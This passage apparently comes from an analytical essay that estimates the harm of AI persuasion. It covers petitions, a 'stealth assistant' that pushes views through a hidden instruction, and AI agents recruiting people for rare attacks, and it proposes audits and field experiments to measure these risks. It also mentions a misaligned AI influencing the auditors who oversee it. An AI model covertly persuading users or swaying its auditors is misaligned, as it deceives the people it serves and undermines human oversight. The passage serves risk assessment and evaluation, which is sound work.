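| Low engagement | 1,773 (r = 0.9%, measured with advertisements) | 61,000 (r = 25%, assumed) | 0.5 (r = 0.1%, assumed) |
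| High engagement | 19,700 (r = 10%, assumed) | 245,000 (r = 100%, the maximum) | 25 (r = 5%, assumed) |
| Low persistence | 591 (d = 0.15, measured for opinions after ten months) | 75,000 (60% of the effect left, measured for another topic after three weeks) | 1 (d = 0.1, assumed) |
| High persistence | 3,940 (d = 1, the maximum) | 257,000 (about twice the effect, estimated for recent openings) | 10 (d = 1, the maximum) |

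For the petition, engagement changes the result by a factor of 11 and persistence by a factor of almost 7. But the low figure for persistence applies only if the campaign waits ten months to collect the signature, which it would rarely choose to do. When people can act at the end of the conversation, engagement matters much more than persistence.

For the stealth assistant, reach and timing matter about equally. Reaching every user, or making its arguments on the last day before the vote, might double the effect, but neither would bring it close to the effect of open conversations with everyone.

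Engagement appears to matter most for the demanding act, but only because its assumed range in the table is wider. Persistence also has a different meaning for this act, because the operator needs a recruit to stay willing through days or weeks of preparation. The operator could try to maintain the effect by staying in touch. Cheap agents that can run continuously could add the most by doing this, compared with a single paid conversation.

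For rare and serious acts such as attacks, the chance that at least one happens also matters more than the expected number. If attacks occur independently and the expected number is 5, the chance of at least one is over 99 percent. If that estimate is ten times too high, the expected number is 0.5 and the chance is still 39 percent. If it is a hundred times too high, the chance is about 5 percent. A threat model can therefore overestimate the number of attacks tenfold and still be right that an attack is a real possibility.

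The formula counts acts but not the damage they do. A petition with 3,940 extra signatures may change nothing, while one fire can kill people. The formula also counts helpers separately from the people they bring. If each of the five recruits organised a rally that drew 50 others who would not otherwise have attended, s would be 50 and the total would be 255 participants, though the operator would have had to persuade only five.

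### Two opposite mistakes

A threat model exaggerates the effect of persuasion if it applies a result from paid survey participants to a whole population, including people who never have the conversation. In a country of 50 million adults, an effect of 19.7 percentage points would produce 9.85 million new signatures if every adult had the conversation, but only 197,000 if 2 percent did. Both figures assume that unpaid people would respond as strongly as paid participants. Using the full effect to predict a vote several months later would exaggerate it further.

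The effect of a paid conversation may be a better guide when people have to listen anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that a misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, could influence the people who audit it. Auditors read the system's answers as part of their job, so r is close to 1, and persuading one auditor might be enough. But they would also be experienced and probably suspicious, so the effect on the public is still a poor guide to the effect on them.

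A chatbot can increase offline action without changing anyone's opinion, so finding no average effect on opinions does not prove safety. Suppose that 1,000 people, 500 of whom already support a protest, talk with a chatbot that changes no opinions but tells supporters when and where to meet. If the share of supporters who attend rises from 20 to 50 percent, 150 more people attend. An average can also obscure rare cases, such as the five people in a million who commit the acts described in the third scenario.

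The stealth experiment's null result makes it unlikely that a restrained hidden instruction could greatly change a whole population's view of basic income in two months. The possibility that a few people might still be vulnerable is not a reason to dismiss that result. But the experiment tested only one kind of outcome, and it provides very little evidence about recruitment or about a chatbot that encourages a user's own dangerous plan.

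Both mistakes can occur in the same assessment. Someone who extrapolates from paid surveys may conclude that chatbots will decide elections, and therefore focus on public opinion. When field studies find only small effects on opinion, the same person may decide there was no danger and stop looking, without having checked for rare acts.

### What evaluators should measure

Velez and colleagues recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use as well as how persuasive it is. A method from their experiment could do much of this measurement without persuading anyone. To predict which participants would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them, they took participants' earlier conversations with the normal chatbot, generated new replies under the hidden instruction, and counted how many of those replies argued for the assigned side. A company could run the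 same test on a sample of past conversations, with privacy protections, for immigration, elections or any other subject.

Outside auditors could look for covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking for sudden shifts in its arguments or sources. They should include questions about work, money and health, because a stealth campaign would hide political remarks in those answers. This would work less well if a company targeted particular users, since an auditor's test account might never receive the altered answers.

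Tests of persuasion should also record what people do, as Hackenburg and colleagues urge. The results should be reported separately for people who already agreed with the message and people who did not. One comparison group should receive the same request in a leaflet or an ordinary message, so that researchers can measure what the AI adds. Some participants should get the chance to act weeks later, and some actions should require real time or money.

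Petition campaigns would be a good place to start testing outside paid surveys. Suppose 1 percent of people sign without an invitation to talk with the chatbot, and the invitation adds 0.39 percentage points, as in the first scenario. An experiment would need about 12,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which a large charity could easily manage. The result would include everyone who ignored the invitation, so researchers wouldn't have to guess r.

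Recruitment needs a different kind of test. Researchers can't ask people to commit crimes, but they could enrol consenting adults in a study of online requests and ask them to do something harmless but inconvenient, such as travelling across a city early on a Sunday. They could randomly assign each participant to receive the request from an AI agent, a human recruiter or a single written message. They should record how many people reply, agree, stay in touch and turn up, because a safeguard might work at one of these stages and not at another. Google DeepMind plans to study how audio, video and the ability to act as an agent affect manipulation, and this experiment would be a natural extension of that work.

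Such a test would have to be large to be reassuring. If none of 3,000 people did what the agent asked, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which is the rate the third scenario assumes among people who engage. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 people with no successes, and even then the result would apply only to the kind of act and the kind of people tested.
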